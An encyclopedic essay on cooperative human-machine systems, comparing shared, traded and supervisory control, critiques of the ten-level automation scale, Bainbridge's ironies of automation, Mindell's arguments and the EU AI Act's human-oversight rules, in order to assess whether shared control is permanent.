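# Cooperative human-machine systems and the claim that shared control is here to stay

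## What counts as a cooperative human-machine system

In a cooperative human-machine system, a person and an automated system both influence how a task goes, either at the same time or in turns. Examples include a pilot and an autopilot, a driver and software that helps turn the steering wheel, and a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Engineers and psychologists have studied these systems since the middle of the twentieth century, at first mostly in aviation and the remote handling of dangerous materials, and later in cars, surgery and software.

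Many designers of these systems hold that "shared control" is the normal way to run work in which mistakes can kill people, and that it will remain so. They think designers should plan for a lasting partnership between person and machine, rather than expect better software to take over the person's part. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about airliners, cars, trains and AI agents, and partly on how shared control is defined. The term has a strict and a loose meaning, and the claim is much easier to defend under the loose one.

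### Five ways to keep a car in its lane

Automation means that a machine performs a function that a person performs or could perform. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, describe an older habit of separating assistance, in which the machine supports the person, from automation proper, in which the machine takes over the main task under certain conditions. Most of the interesting cases fall between the two. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, stress that automation also changes the work left to the person. For example, a driver who no longer steers may now have to watch the machine that does.

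Keeping a car in its lane is a simple enough task to show the main human-machine arrangements side by side. A person or machine must sense where the car is between the markings, decide on a correction and turn the wheel.

| Arrangement | Senses the lane | Decides the correction | Turns the wheel | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Driver | Driver | Driver | Nobody else |
| Shared control | Usually both | Both, continuously | Both, on the same wheel | Driver, by steering against the system |
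| Traded control | Whoever has control at the time | Whoever has control | Whoever has control | Driver, by taking the wheel back |
| Supervisory control | System; the driver also watches | System, within goals the driver sets | System | Driver, at any moment |
| Full autonomy | System | System | System | Nobody during the drive |

Under shared control, the driver and the system turn the same steering wheel at the same time, and both affect the result. Flemisch and colleagues require at minimum that the two act together; both usually perceive the road too, but they don't have to. Under traded control, one party does the whole task for a period and then hands it over to the other. A takeover is the moment when a person must resume a task that the machine was doing.

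Supervisory control comes from work on remote robots. According to *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018), the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967 for machines that could reach some goals by themselves while a person set the intermediate ones. In a car under supervisory control, the driver picks the lane and speed, watches the road and steps in if something looks wrong. Flemisch and colleagues class this as a special form of traded control in which the supervisor perceives and thinks throughout but starts to act only when taking back control. Under full autonomy, no one supervises the car, and any passenger has no part in steering it.

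The distinction between sharing and trading control goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines. In their usage, a person and a computer share control when both are active at the same time, and trade control when they are active at different times. A computer that shares control can relieve the person of effort or extend what the person can do, while a computer that holds control can back up or replace the person. Later authors added partitioning, in which, for example, the driver steers while the machine manages the speed. This counts as sharing if the task is defined as driving, but not if it is defined as keeping the lane, which the driver does by hand.

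Real designs can also combine sharing and trading of control in a single trip. Flemisch and colleagues describe H-Mode, an experimental scheme in which the driver moves between settings named after terms from horse riding. The driver has about 80 per cent of the control with a "tight rein" and about 20 per cent with a "loose rein", and the system has the rest. With a "secured rein", the system has full control.

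### The ten-level scale and its critics

Sheridan and Verplank's report also contained the best-known attempt to put such arrangements in order, a scale of ten levels. In the condensed form that most later authors reproduce, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
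4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It leaves the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything, acts, and ignores the person.

Most people who cite the scale know only this list. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original and found a three-page table with one column for the person's functions, another for the computer's, and arrows between them. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Deciding whether to change lane now is one such step, and an hour of motorway driving involves many. Later researchers dropped the human column and applied the ten lines to whole systems, which may be why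 Sheridan expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken them.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to placing systems on a single line between human control and computer automation, because designers who do so will assume that more of one must mean less of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) uses two axes instead. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Piano playing and cycling combine high human control with low automation, and people like them that way. Mousetraps are low on both. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer incisions in hard-to-reach places illustrates this combination.

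He also warns of danger at both extremes. One example he gives of too much automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the manual did not mention and which pilots were not trained to override. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. One such interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground.

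Shneiderman's argument is strong for whole tasks but weaker for single decisions. If software changes lane without asking, the driver did not make that choice, and putting control and automation on separate axes does not change that. The driver can still have control elsewhere, through a setting that forbids lane changes in heavy rain or a button that cancels one. High control and high automation can coexist because a task contains many decisions, whereas the 1978 table was about a single decision.

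Johnson and colleagues make a different objection, that "level of autonomy" does not name a single quantity. Autonomy can mean self-sufficiency, which is how far a machine can work without help, or self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside direction. Their example is a machine at around level 6, which selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. Its level makes it semi-autonomous. But it is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do every part of the work, and not autonomous at all in the sense of self-directedness, because it works entirely at a person's direction. The boundaries of the task matter just as much, since nearly any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, had to find their way round a set course by themselves, but they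 could not have gone to the shop for groceries.

Their alternative is to map who depends on whom. For each step, the designer fills in four columns: what the person does, what the person depends on the computer for, what the computer does, and what the computer depends on the person for. A slide deck from IHMC (2017), the Florida research institute where several of them worked, defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage such dependencies in joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the work stops without them. Others are soft, meaning either party could manage alone but does better with a warning, a progress report or a remark that it has started to rain.

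For lane keeping, the map might show that the driver depends on the system to indicate clearly whether it is on and to warn when it is having trouble detecting the lane markings. The system may depend on the driver to notice roadworks ahead and choose a lane that continues past them. Rating the car at level 6 leaves out these dependencies. However, the map is long and specific to one task, and nobody can use it to rank two products. A regulator who must separate cars that require a licensed driver from cars that don't will still want some kind of scale.

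The two critics disagree with each other. Johnson and colleagues want machines to become more like teammates. Shneiderman rejects the comparison, naming a later paper by Johnson's group. He argues that computers should support what people do, and that human responsibility becomes less clear when designers think of computers as partners. For a lane-keeping system, the two positions would probably produce similar designs, with a visible state, predictable behaviour and an easy override. They would differ when something went wrong and someone had to be held responsible. We can call a system cooperative without settling this dispute, since a system can meet the definition at the head of this section without having intentions or loyalties.

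Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, still disagree about whether to fix the scale or drop it. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes several of them from a set of journal commentaries. Greg Jamieson and a colleague thought the levels approach had lost momentum and was nearing a crisis. John Lee suggested that designers of automated vehicles would gain more from using several perspectives than from further refining the question of who does what. Sheridan himself doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, and expected it to keep relying on experience and trial and error.

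Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, whom Flemisch and colleagues list among the first to write about cooperation between people and machines, proposed changing the unit of study to the person and machine together, which they call a joint cognitive system. They judge this system by whether it keeps the situation under control. In driving, for example, the test is whether the car stays in its lane with this driver and this software, on a wet night as well as a dry afternoon. A good driver and good software can still work badly together. If the software hands over control on a bend while the driver is looking at the radio, blaming either one alone explains little.

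### Layers of a task, and what makes a partner cooperative

Flemisch and colleagues tried to bring the competing vocabularies into one framework, and they begin with the example of a person carrying a small table across a room. Alone, the person controls the table's movement. If a second person takes the other end, the two share both the load and the control. A wagon in place of the second person would bear weight but control nothing, so one would call it assistance. A robot that senses obstacles and tries not to bump the table into them would share control with the person.

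Then a third person stands to one side and calls out "turn around" or "you first". Does this person share control of the table? If the carriers do as they hear, one might be tempted to say yes. The authors answer with a set of layers:

- The **operational** layer is the immediate handling: keeping the table level, or the car between the lines.
- The **tactical** layer concerns the next manoeuvre: which way round to take the table through the door, or whether to overtake. The third person works here.
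- The **strategic** layer holds the plan: why the table has to move and where to, or which route to drive.

For vehicles, the layers are also called control, guidance and navigation, and are ordered by urgency. Abbink and colleagues add an execution layer at the bottom, where a decision becomes a signal to a muscle or a motor. Person and machine can divide the work differently on each layer. They may share the steering while the driver alone picks the route, or the machine may do all the steering while the driver decides when to overtake. The phrase "the car drives itself" is therefore ambiguous unless the layer is specified.

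Flemisch and colleagues describe a further layer, which they call cooperational, that runs across the others. It covers communication about the cooperation itself, such as who has the wheel, whether a handover is coming, and how much help the driver currently wants. Two people carrying a table can communicate this with glances and grunts, but designers have to build a way to do it into a human-machine system.

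Earlier work by Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine and others makes a related distinction between know-how, the ability to control part of a process, and know-how-to-cooperate, the ability to do so alongside others working on the same process. Know-how-to-cooperate includes forming a model of the partner, finding common goals, managing interference and making the partner's work easier. A lane-keeping system that holds the centre line perfectly but switches off silently has very little of it, despite its know-how. The authors add that the partners need a common work space, an interface that uses sights, sounds or forces to convey the state of the process and what each party is doing and is about to do.

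How cooperative must a machine be to count? Flemisch and colleagues decline to give a strict definition. They borrow Wittgenstein's treatment of the word "game", which people use perfectly well although no single feature is common to all games, and list attributes that matter in general:

- the machine can do enough by itself to take on higher levels of automation;
- people can interact with it intuitively;
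- its goals, values and way of representing an action are compatible with the person's;
- each party can follow and predict the other's abilities and intentions;
- control can move back and forth;
- some procedure settles conflicts;
- both sides adapt while staying stable enough to rely on.

A system can have more or fewer of these, so cooperativeness comes in degrees. Shared control doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two agents steering with the same wheel share control even if they are fighting over it. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, measured cooperation by comparing the direction of each party's steering effort with the direction the car moves. If both push the way the car goes, the driver leads and the system cooperates. If the car follows the driver while the system pushes the other way, the driver still leads, but the two are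 in conflict. When the system leads, the method can't reliably distinguish a driver who is going along with it from one who is resisting and losing, which a designer would want to know.

### The strict and the loose sense of "shared control"

Researchers increasingly used the term "shared control" without agreeing on its meaning. Abbink and colleagues counted 348 publications containing the term in the IEEE engineering library for 1966 to 1999, and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016. Many didn't define it, and the definitions in the rest differed. In an early definition from Sheridan, a person supervises some variables and directly controls others. In other definitions, the robot handles low-level functions while the person keeps high-level control.

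Abbink and colleagues propose a definition with three conditions. The person and the robot must act together in time, both must take part in a full cycle of perceiving and acting, and either must be able to carry out the task alone under ideal circumstances.

The requirement to act together in time excludes traded control, because a driver who leaves the loop and comes back later is not sharing anything in between. The requirement to support the full cycle of perceiving and acting excludes warning systems. A device that beeps when the car drifts over the line detects the drift but does not steer, so it supports only the driver's perception. Decision aids are excluded for the same reason. The third condition excludes some forms of stability control, which keeps a high-performance aircraft or car from going out of control by making corrections faster than a person can. If the computer failed,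 the person could not make those corrections, so the two are not sharing a task.

The third condition is hard to reconcile with their decision to count exoskeletons, robotic prostheses and intelligent wheelchairs as shared control, because some users of these devices could not do the task alone. Perhaps "ideal circumstances" covers having a body without the impairment, but then it is less clear why it should not also cover a pilot having quicker reflexes.

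In the loose sense, shared control means any cooperative system, including trading and supervision. Wada uses "cooperative control" for this wider range and restricts shared control to one operational task through one input, such as the steering wheel. Flemisch and colleagues ask anyone who extends the term "shared control" beyond physical contact to say so explicitly, but few people outside the specialist literature do.

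The claim that shared control is the norm depends on the loose definition. Abbink and colleagues themselves describe aviation as among the best-known applications of traded control, with trained operators as a backup for the automation. A pilot watching an autopilot therefore falls outside the strict definition, as do a remote worker who answers a query from a stopped robotaxi and a doctor who reads a scan after the software has finished. Without these cases, what remains is mostly steering assistance, surgical robots, powered wheelchairs and laboratory prototypes, which are too few to make shared control the norm.

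Reading the claim loosely makes it more plausible but less informative, because it then means only that a person is involved somehow, and a driver with both hands on the wheel counts the same as a technician who takes one call a week. The loose reading also has less support. The expected benefits of sharing in the strict sense, where each party directly perceives how the other is shaping the action, do not necessarily extend to a technician waiting for a call. Even for strict sharing, the evidence was thin in 2018. Abbink and colleagues believed that sharing could reduce the known problems of trading control, but conceded that solid proof was lacking because researchers had mostly compared sharing with manual control.

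### Where the person stands

"A person is involved" is too broad a description for comparing industries. Distinguishing four human roles is enough for most purposes.

- **Acting:** the person does part of the task while it is under way, alone or with the machine.
- **Supervising:** the machine does the task and the person watches, ready to step in.
- **On call:** the person attends to something else and responds when the machine or a colleague asks.
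- **Outside operation:** people design the system, maintain it and write its rules, but have no part in any particular run.

The practical difference between supervising and being on call is who has to notice a problem. A supervising driver must notice if the car drifts, while a driver on call can read a book and relies on the system to detect its own limits in time. Only the last role is compatible with full autonomy.

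The roles are defined relative to a task, so they depend on how broadly the task is drawn. Johnson and colleagues warn about dividing tasks into small pieces, but drawing them too broadly can also mislead. If driving includes repairing the car, mapping the roads and passing traffic laws, no machine will ever be autonomous. If it means only holding a straight lane for ten seconds, an ordinary car with lane assistance may qualify. The claim that people will always be needed can therefore be made true by widening the task until it includes something a person does. A fair test defines the task beforehand as the job the customer wants done, such as carrying a passenger from one address to another, and counts only the people who take part while that job is under way.

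The definition also has to specify the operating conditions. Every automated system has an operating domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions its designers built it for. Abbink and colleagues call it a myth that robots can be fully autonomous "always and everywhere", but they accept that full automation works where the surroundings are highly predictable and the consequences of failure are acceptable, as on a conveyor belt. A machine that can't operate autonomously everywhere could therefore still need no human within its operating domain.

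How useful people can be when they supervise or wait on call depends on two kinds of awareness. Situation awareness is perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver with situation awareness sees the lorry, realises that it is slowing down and expects the gap to close. Mode awareness is knowing which functions the automation is currently running. A driver who believes that the car is steering when it is only holding its speed may leave the lane even with an excellent view of the road. According to Flemisch and colleagues, takeovers are slow mainly because drivers have lost situation awareness and need more time to work out what is happening on the road than to move their hands and feet back to the controls.

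More cooperation does not always help. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had people carry out a changing control task with different parts of it automated. Performance was significantly worse when person and system generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Researchers call it complementarity when person and machine together do better than the better of the two alone, but a system can meet every definition of cooperation given here without achieving this.

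## The argument that shared control is permanent

People who say that shared control is here to stay mostly use the term in its loose sense, and they often make more than one claim. They may be making a claim about prevalence, that most automated systems in serious use today are cooperative. They may also be making a claim about permanence, that these systems will stay cooperative because the technology is not heading toward full autonomy. Flemisch and colleagues come close to this second claim when they expect assistance and automation to "prevail and extend towards cooperative and symbiotic relationships". Or they may be making a claim about design, that engineers should build systems as if the cooperation will last, which can be right even if the forecast is wrong.

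### What would count against each claim

Counting would settle the claim of prevalence, but the result depends on what one counts. A count of devices would contradict the claim, because airbags, automatic doors and passenger lifts far outnumber airliners and work without anyone watching over them. The claim's defenders mean only difficult, dangerous or expensive work that trained people used to do from start to finish, and for that work the claim is probably true today. But it would become empty if they excluded each job once a machine had taken it over, as machines did with the work of lift attendants.

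The claim that shared control is permanent is a forecast. The best evidence against it would be a service that once needed people but has since run for years within its operating domain with nobody acting, supervising or on call, at a level of safety its users accept. One such service would refute the claim that control will always be shared, but it would take several, in different kinds of work, to refute the claim that it will mostly be shared. A steady decline in human involvement would be weaker evidence. For example, if one remote helper looks after five machines this year and fifty a few years from now, each machine is getting less human help, though cooperation hasn't ended. Evidence for permanence would be companies trying to remove people and having to bring them back.

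Testing the design claim would require comparing accidents and cost for two ways of doing the same job, one that keeps a person involved and one that doesn't. The distant future matters less for this claim. Airlines expect to fly an aircraft for decades, and its manufacturer only needs to know whether there will be pilots on board for that long. The design claim can also be wrong even if the forecast is right, because people may stay in a system but make its results worse. In that case, the sensible design gives them less to do.

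The prevalence of shared control today is weak evidence that it will last. Horses pulled most road vehicles in 1900, but motor vehicles later replaced them. Anyone arguing that shared control is permanent needs to give reasons why people will keep a role alongside machines.

### Events that no designer foresaw

One reason, from engineering, is that a designer cannot work out in advance the right response to every possible disturbance. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, concluded that the designer needs the operators as representatives on site. When something happens that the automation does not cover, their work is "a completion of the system design". Suppose that the engineers of a chemical plant have programmed one response to a failed pump and another to a stuck valve. If both happen together while a sensor is out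 for repair, and neither response fits, the operators have to do the engineers' job and devise a new one.

Operators can do this only if they know what the engineers knew, and Rasmussen and Goodstein thought they often don't. Manuals explain how the equipment works but seldom why the designers chose it or set a limit where they did. An operator deciding whether to override an interlock in an emergency needs to know what the interlock is there to prevent. When plant owners ask their suppliers such questions, they often find that the person who knew has moved to another post, and somebody has to search the minutes of old project meetings. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore wanted designers to use the computer to give operators the designers' own models of the plant, instead of trying to write ever more complete instructions.

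Few engineers would dispute the premise. But the conclusion also depends on a person on the spot handling the unforeseen event better than the machine's own fallback would. This is plausible for an aircraft over the ocean and much less so for a machine that can simply stop. In addition, Rasmussen and Goodstein were writing about automation that followed rules set by its designers. Software that learns from examples can sometimes handle a situation nobody listed and can fail in one that looked routine, so the situations a machine can't handle are no longer quite the same as those its designers didn't foresee.

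They also made an exception for some abnormal events, where the time to react is so short, or the consequences so serious, that they did not want to leave control to people at all. For these events, the designer should analyse a representative set of scenarios and either automate the response or order operators to follow a fixed procedure. In practice, they added, operators still have a role, because designers are rarely confident enough to rely on these measures alone and tell operators to check that the automatic protection has worked and to step in if it hasn't.

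### Cost, public refusal and Mindell's three myths

Two more reasons have little to do with what machines can do. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) expected substantial human involvement always to remain, because efficiency is not the only criterion. Automating some parts of a job may cost more than the product is worth. A factory might automate its normal running but leave a rare and awkward start-up procedure to its staff. The public may also refuse high-risk systems that have no human part. Both are good reasons why people are still involved, but they depend on prices and attitudes, which change, so they don't show that people always will be.

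David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT and a qualified pilot, made a broader case in a book of 2015. A review of *Our Robots, Ourselves* quotes the three myths that he set out to dispel:

- **Linear progress:** the idea that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote presence and then to fully autonomous robots.
- **Replacement:** the idea that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell replies that automation rarely just mechanises a task. It tends to make the task more complex, and often adds to the workload or shifts it elsewhere.
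- **Full autonomy:** the idea that robots can operate entirely on their own. In his view automation changes the kind of human involvement that a system needs but does not eliminate it.

Mindell's evidence comes mainly from extreme environments. For decades engineers thought of fully automatic submersibles as the next step in deep-sea exploration. According to MIT News' *Robots and us*, better communications made such vehicles less useful, because a submersible works better with even a little contact with the people monitoring it. Early plans for Apollo had the astronauts travelling as passengers. Partly because of their feedback, they ended up handling many critical functions, including the landings, with a computer's help. Mindell thinks the computer made the spacecraft less automated and moved it closer to what he calls "the perfect 5" on Sheridan's ten-level scale. In Robohub's *On the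 future of human-centered robotics* (2017), he added the Predator drone, which its planners had imagined flying without human assistance but which ended up needing hundreds of people.

These cases show that people can return to a system whose planners meant to do without them, but they are a poor sample of automation in general. Dives and Moon landings are rare, expensive missions, meant partly to let people explore. Scientists who can see the sea floor will want to choose where to look next, while a taxi passenger only wants to arrive. The astronauts were also pilots, with their own reasons for wanting to fly.

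Automation can move people to other work and still reduce the number needed. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* reports that automation allows some cargo ships and oil tankers to sail with a crew of 8 to 12, compared with 30 to 40 four decades earlier. Some of the crew's work may have moved ashore, but it is unlikely that all of it did. Lee and Seppelt still argue that people's role becomes more important as automation becomes more powerful. If automation lets one person do the work of ten, that person's mistakes also have wider effects. Smaller crews therefore do not refute the design claim, but they do count against the view that automation leaves the amount of human work unchanged.

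In 2015 Mindell applied the pattern to cars. He predicted that the fully driverless model, which Google was then pursuing, would not be the most successful one. He argued that Google's cars would have to identify every nearby object correctly, rely on perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches, and that people would be uncomfortable handing something as basic as driving to "a big, opaque corporation". The results so far are mixed, since driverless taxis now carry passengers but still rely on people for help. Mindell said that he was arguing from 40 years of examples rather than first principles, which is a strength because new examples can count against him. Two years later he acknowledged that the history of technology "does not predict the future".

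### Predictable surroundings and tolerable failures

Abbink and colleagues argue that some human control is necessary unless the surroundings are predictable and failure is tolerable. They reason that what a robot can do depends on the situation, and that its limits can shift quickly and without warning. A lane-keeping system that works well on dry asphalt may suddenly lose the markings when low sun hits a wet road. If the machine can reliably detect its limits in good time, they think trading control may be the better choice, since the person can safely attend to something else until asked to take over. If the limits shift too fast for that, the person has to be involved already.

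This is more useful than a blanket "always", because it implies that people will stay in some kinds of work and not in others. But the condition doesn't fix the border between them. Engineers can make surroundings more predictable by fencing off a track, or by keeping vehicles to mapped streets in good weather. Better software widens the range of situations a machine can handle. What people accept also depends on what they compare it with. Those who already live with the deaths that human drivers cause might come to tolerate a smaller number caused by machines, but an argument about robots can't settle in advance whether they will.

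### Bainbridge's ironies

If people do stay, they need worthwhile work. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is best known for explaining how automation tends to deprive them of it. She wrote mainly about the control rooms of process plants, with a few examples from the flight deck.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge began with designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems, and they can remove only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

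Manual control skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and the process swings around the target. If the temperature starts to swing after an out-of-practice operator takes over, it will be hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too strong. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has already gone wrong, when the job calls for someone more skilled and less busy than average. Knowledge of the process fades in much the same way, as people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation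 could not be expected to have.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing at the moment. Besides the latest readings, operators keep in mind predictions and decisions about what will happen, including what they will do next, and these take time to form. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking charge to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

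Bainbridge thought that people couldn't be relied on even if they only had to monitor the machine and never take over. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the person, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

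The plant's computer takes more factors into account than the operator and decides faster, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has little basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and Seppelt describe, had several of these features. The ship lost its GPS signal, and its navigation system fell back on estimating the position from speed and heading. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on course while its real position drifted many miles away. Nothing on the chart gave the crew a reason to check their position against what they could see outside. They followed it for more than 24 hours, and failed to heed lights on the shore and a change in the colour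 of the water, until the ship ran aground.

Bainbridge's remedies are still the core of the design claim. Operators might control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is unrealistic. Engineers should provide alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. They should also make automation fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. If people must follow the computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. These measures cost money, and the systems that least often need human intervention may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

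The ironies count against one arrangement, in which a machine does nearly everything and an otherwise idle person has to rescue it, so they aren't quite an argument for keeping people in the system. Designers can avoid that arrangement either by keeping people active, which Abbink and colleagues hope that sharing control in the strict sense will do, or by automating the rest of the work. Bainbridge called automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she insisted on a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said, nobody should build the process.

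Google seems to have taken the second way out. According to the review of his book, Mindell suggested that the company probably moved from a car that a person could drive to one without a steering wheel because of problems such as wandering attention and fading skill, and he considered the move a blunder. Someone who accepted all of Bainbridge's paper could agree with either Google or Mindell. Much depends on whether the machine can stop safely when it reaches its limits, and on how often it would have to.

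### Someone must answer for the result

The remaining reason to expect shared control to be permanent is moral and legal. When an automated decision causes someone to lose a job or a limb, people want a human to answer for it, and the law can require this.

The European Union has such a law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and sets special requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Its rules on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar, and to remain aware of automation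 bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

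Article 14 requires at least one person to have a role in a high-risk system's operation. It does not seem to require constant watching, and having someone on call might satisfy it if the risk is low enough.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, commonly called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the date is now 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. According to the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the AI Act for the most part does not apply directly to a further group of products that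 includes cars and aircraft, and corresponding requirements will be added to the laws for each sector in due course.

Article 14 is therefore weak evidence that shared control is permanent. It records what legislators in one part of the world wanted at one time. They postponed the duty by 16 months less than a week before it was due to apply, and they could also narrow or repeal it.

A more serious objection is that compulsory oversight may not work. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these rules demand. The rules can then fail to protect anyone while making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. After an accident, the blame may also fall on the nearest person even though that person had little real control, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The person protects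 the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Bainbridge's impossible monitoring task is one reason Green might be right. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another. People trust an accurate system, and those who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails, so a system becomes harder to supervise as it becomes more capable. The post criticizes Article 14 for neither acknowledging such problems nor seriously addressing them. The first criticism is unfair, since the article names automation bias, but the second is stronger. People can be aware of a tendency and still not resist it, and a warning on a screen won't extend anybody's attention much beyond half an hour. A regulator could make the article stricter by reading the word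 "effectively" literally and refusing any system that nobody can oversee in practice. In any case, an overseer improves the result only if they can tell when the machine is wrong.

Accountability does not require a person in the loop. If a lift falls, the owner, the manufacturer or the maintenance company has to answer for it, and hardly anyone thinks lifts need attendants so that someone can be held responsible. Somebody may well always have to be responsible, but this can be the people who decided how the system would work rather than those who operate it. Holding them responsible may also be fairer, because they made those decisions.

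### Partnership as an interim

On an older view, people and machines will work together closely for a while and then stop. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent that time looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs, most of which machines could do better.

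Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered its own, and he was willing to concede the distant future to them. But he expected "a fairly long interim" first. A group studying the US Air Force's future research needs had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", but that those years should be the most creative and exciting in human history.

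A range of 10 to 500 years is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it shows that the design claim barely depends on shared control being permanent. Licklider thought the partnership worth building even if it lasted only 15 years, and an engineer with a product to deliver would make the same choices whether shared control lasted 50 years or 500.

He was also critical of many of the systems now counted as evidence that shared control is common. In some large computer-centered information and control systems, the operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate, and they were there "more to help than to be helped". These systems were meant to be fully automatic but had fallen short, and he refused to call them symbiotic. If he was right, a large number of systems with people in them may show only that automation is unfinished, not where it is heading.

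Most of the reasons given for thinking shared control is permanent are equally consistent with its being temporary. Costs fall, attitudes shift and engineers learn to cope with more conditions, and any of these changes could end a temporary arrangement. The argument from unforeseen events is harder to answer, because designers will always fail to foresee something, however good their machines become. But people also meet events that nobody prepared them for, and they sometimes handle them badly. For shared control to be permanent, people would have to remain better than machines at improvising, and designers' limited foresight does not show that they will.

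The view that shared control is an interim stage has its own weakness because it sets no deadline for full autonomy. Someone who believes in eventual autonomy can respond to every failure by saying that the technology needs more time.

### Whether anyone, anywhere, counts

People who believe shared control is permanent can also defend the claim by counting more people as part of the system. Bainbridge quotes Bibby and colleagues, who wrote in 1975 that even highly automated systems such as electric power networks need human beings for "supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement", and concluded that automated systems are still man-machine systems. Supervision and adjustment happen while the network is running, but engineers expand and improve any product, including a bridge. Mindell makes a similar objection, and the review of his book displays the line "Only a rock is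 truly autonomous." He argues that enthusiasts for full autonomy overlook the human intentions built into even the most autonomous systems, and the infrastructure around them.

By that standard, the claim would be true even if no one drove, flew or supervised a machine, so it would not predict anything.

Licklider got round this by asking what the operators within a system are there for, while noting that every machine is meant to help somebody outside it. We can draw the same distinction with the four human roles, or by defining the task beforehand as the job the customer wants done. Some cases are still awkward. Most modern lifts have an emergency button that connects passengers to a person, so strictly speaking a lift is not fully autonomous. But that person does nothing to carry passengers to their floor, and only becomes involved once the trip has failed. A remote worker who tells a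 stopped vehicle how to get round an obstacle is in a different position, because the trip may not finish without an answer.

For anyone on call, it matters both how often the machine needs help and what would happen if nobody replied. Licklider pointed out that very unlikely events can add up to a probability much too large to neglect, so a person who is needed on only one trip in 10,000 may still be essential to safety.

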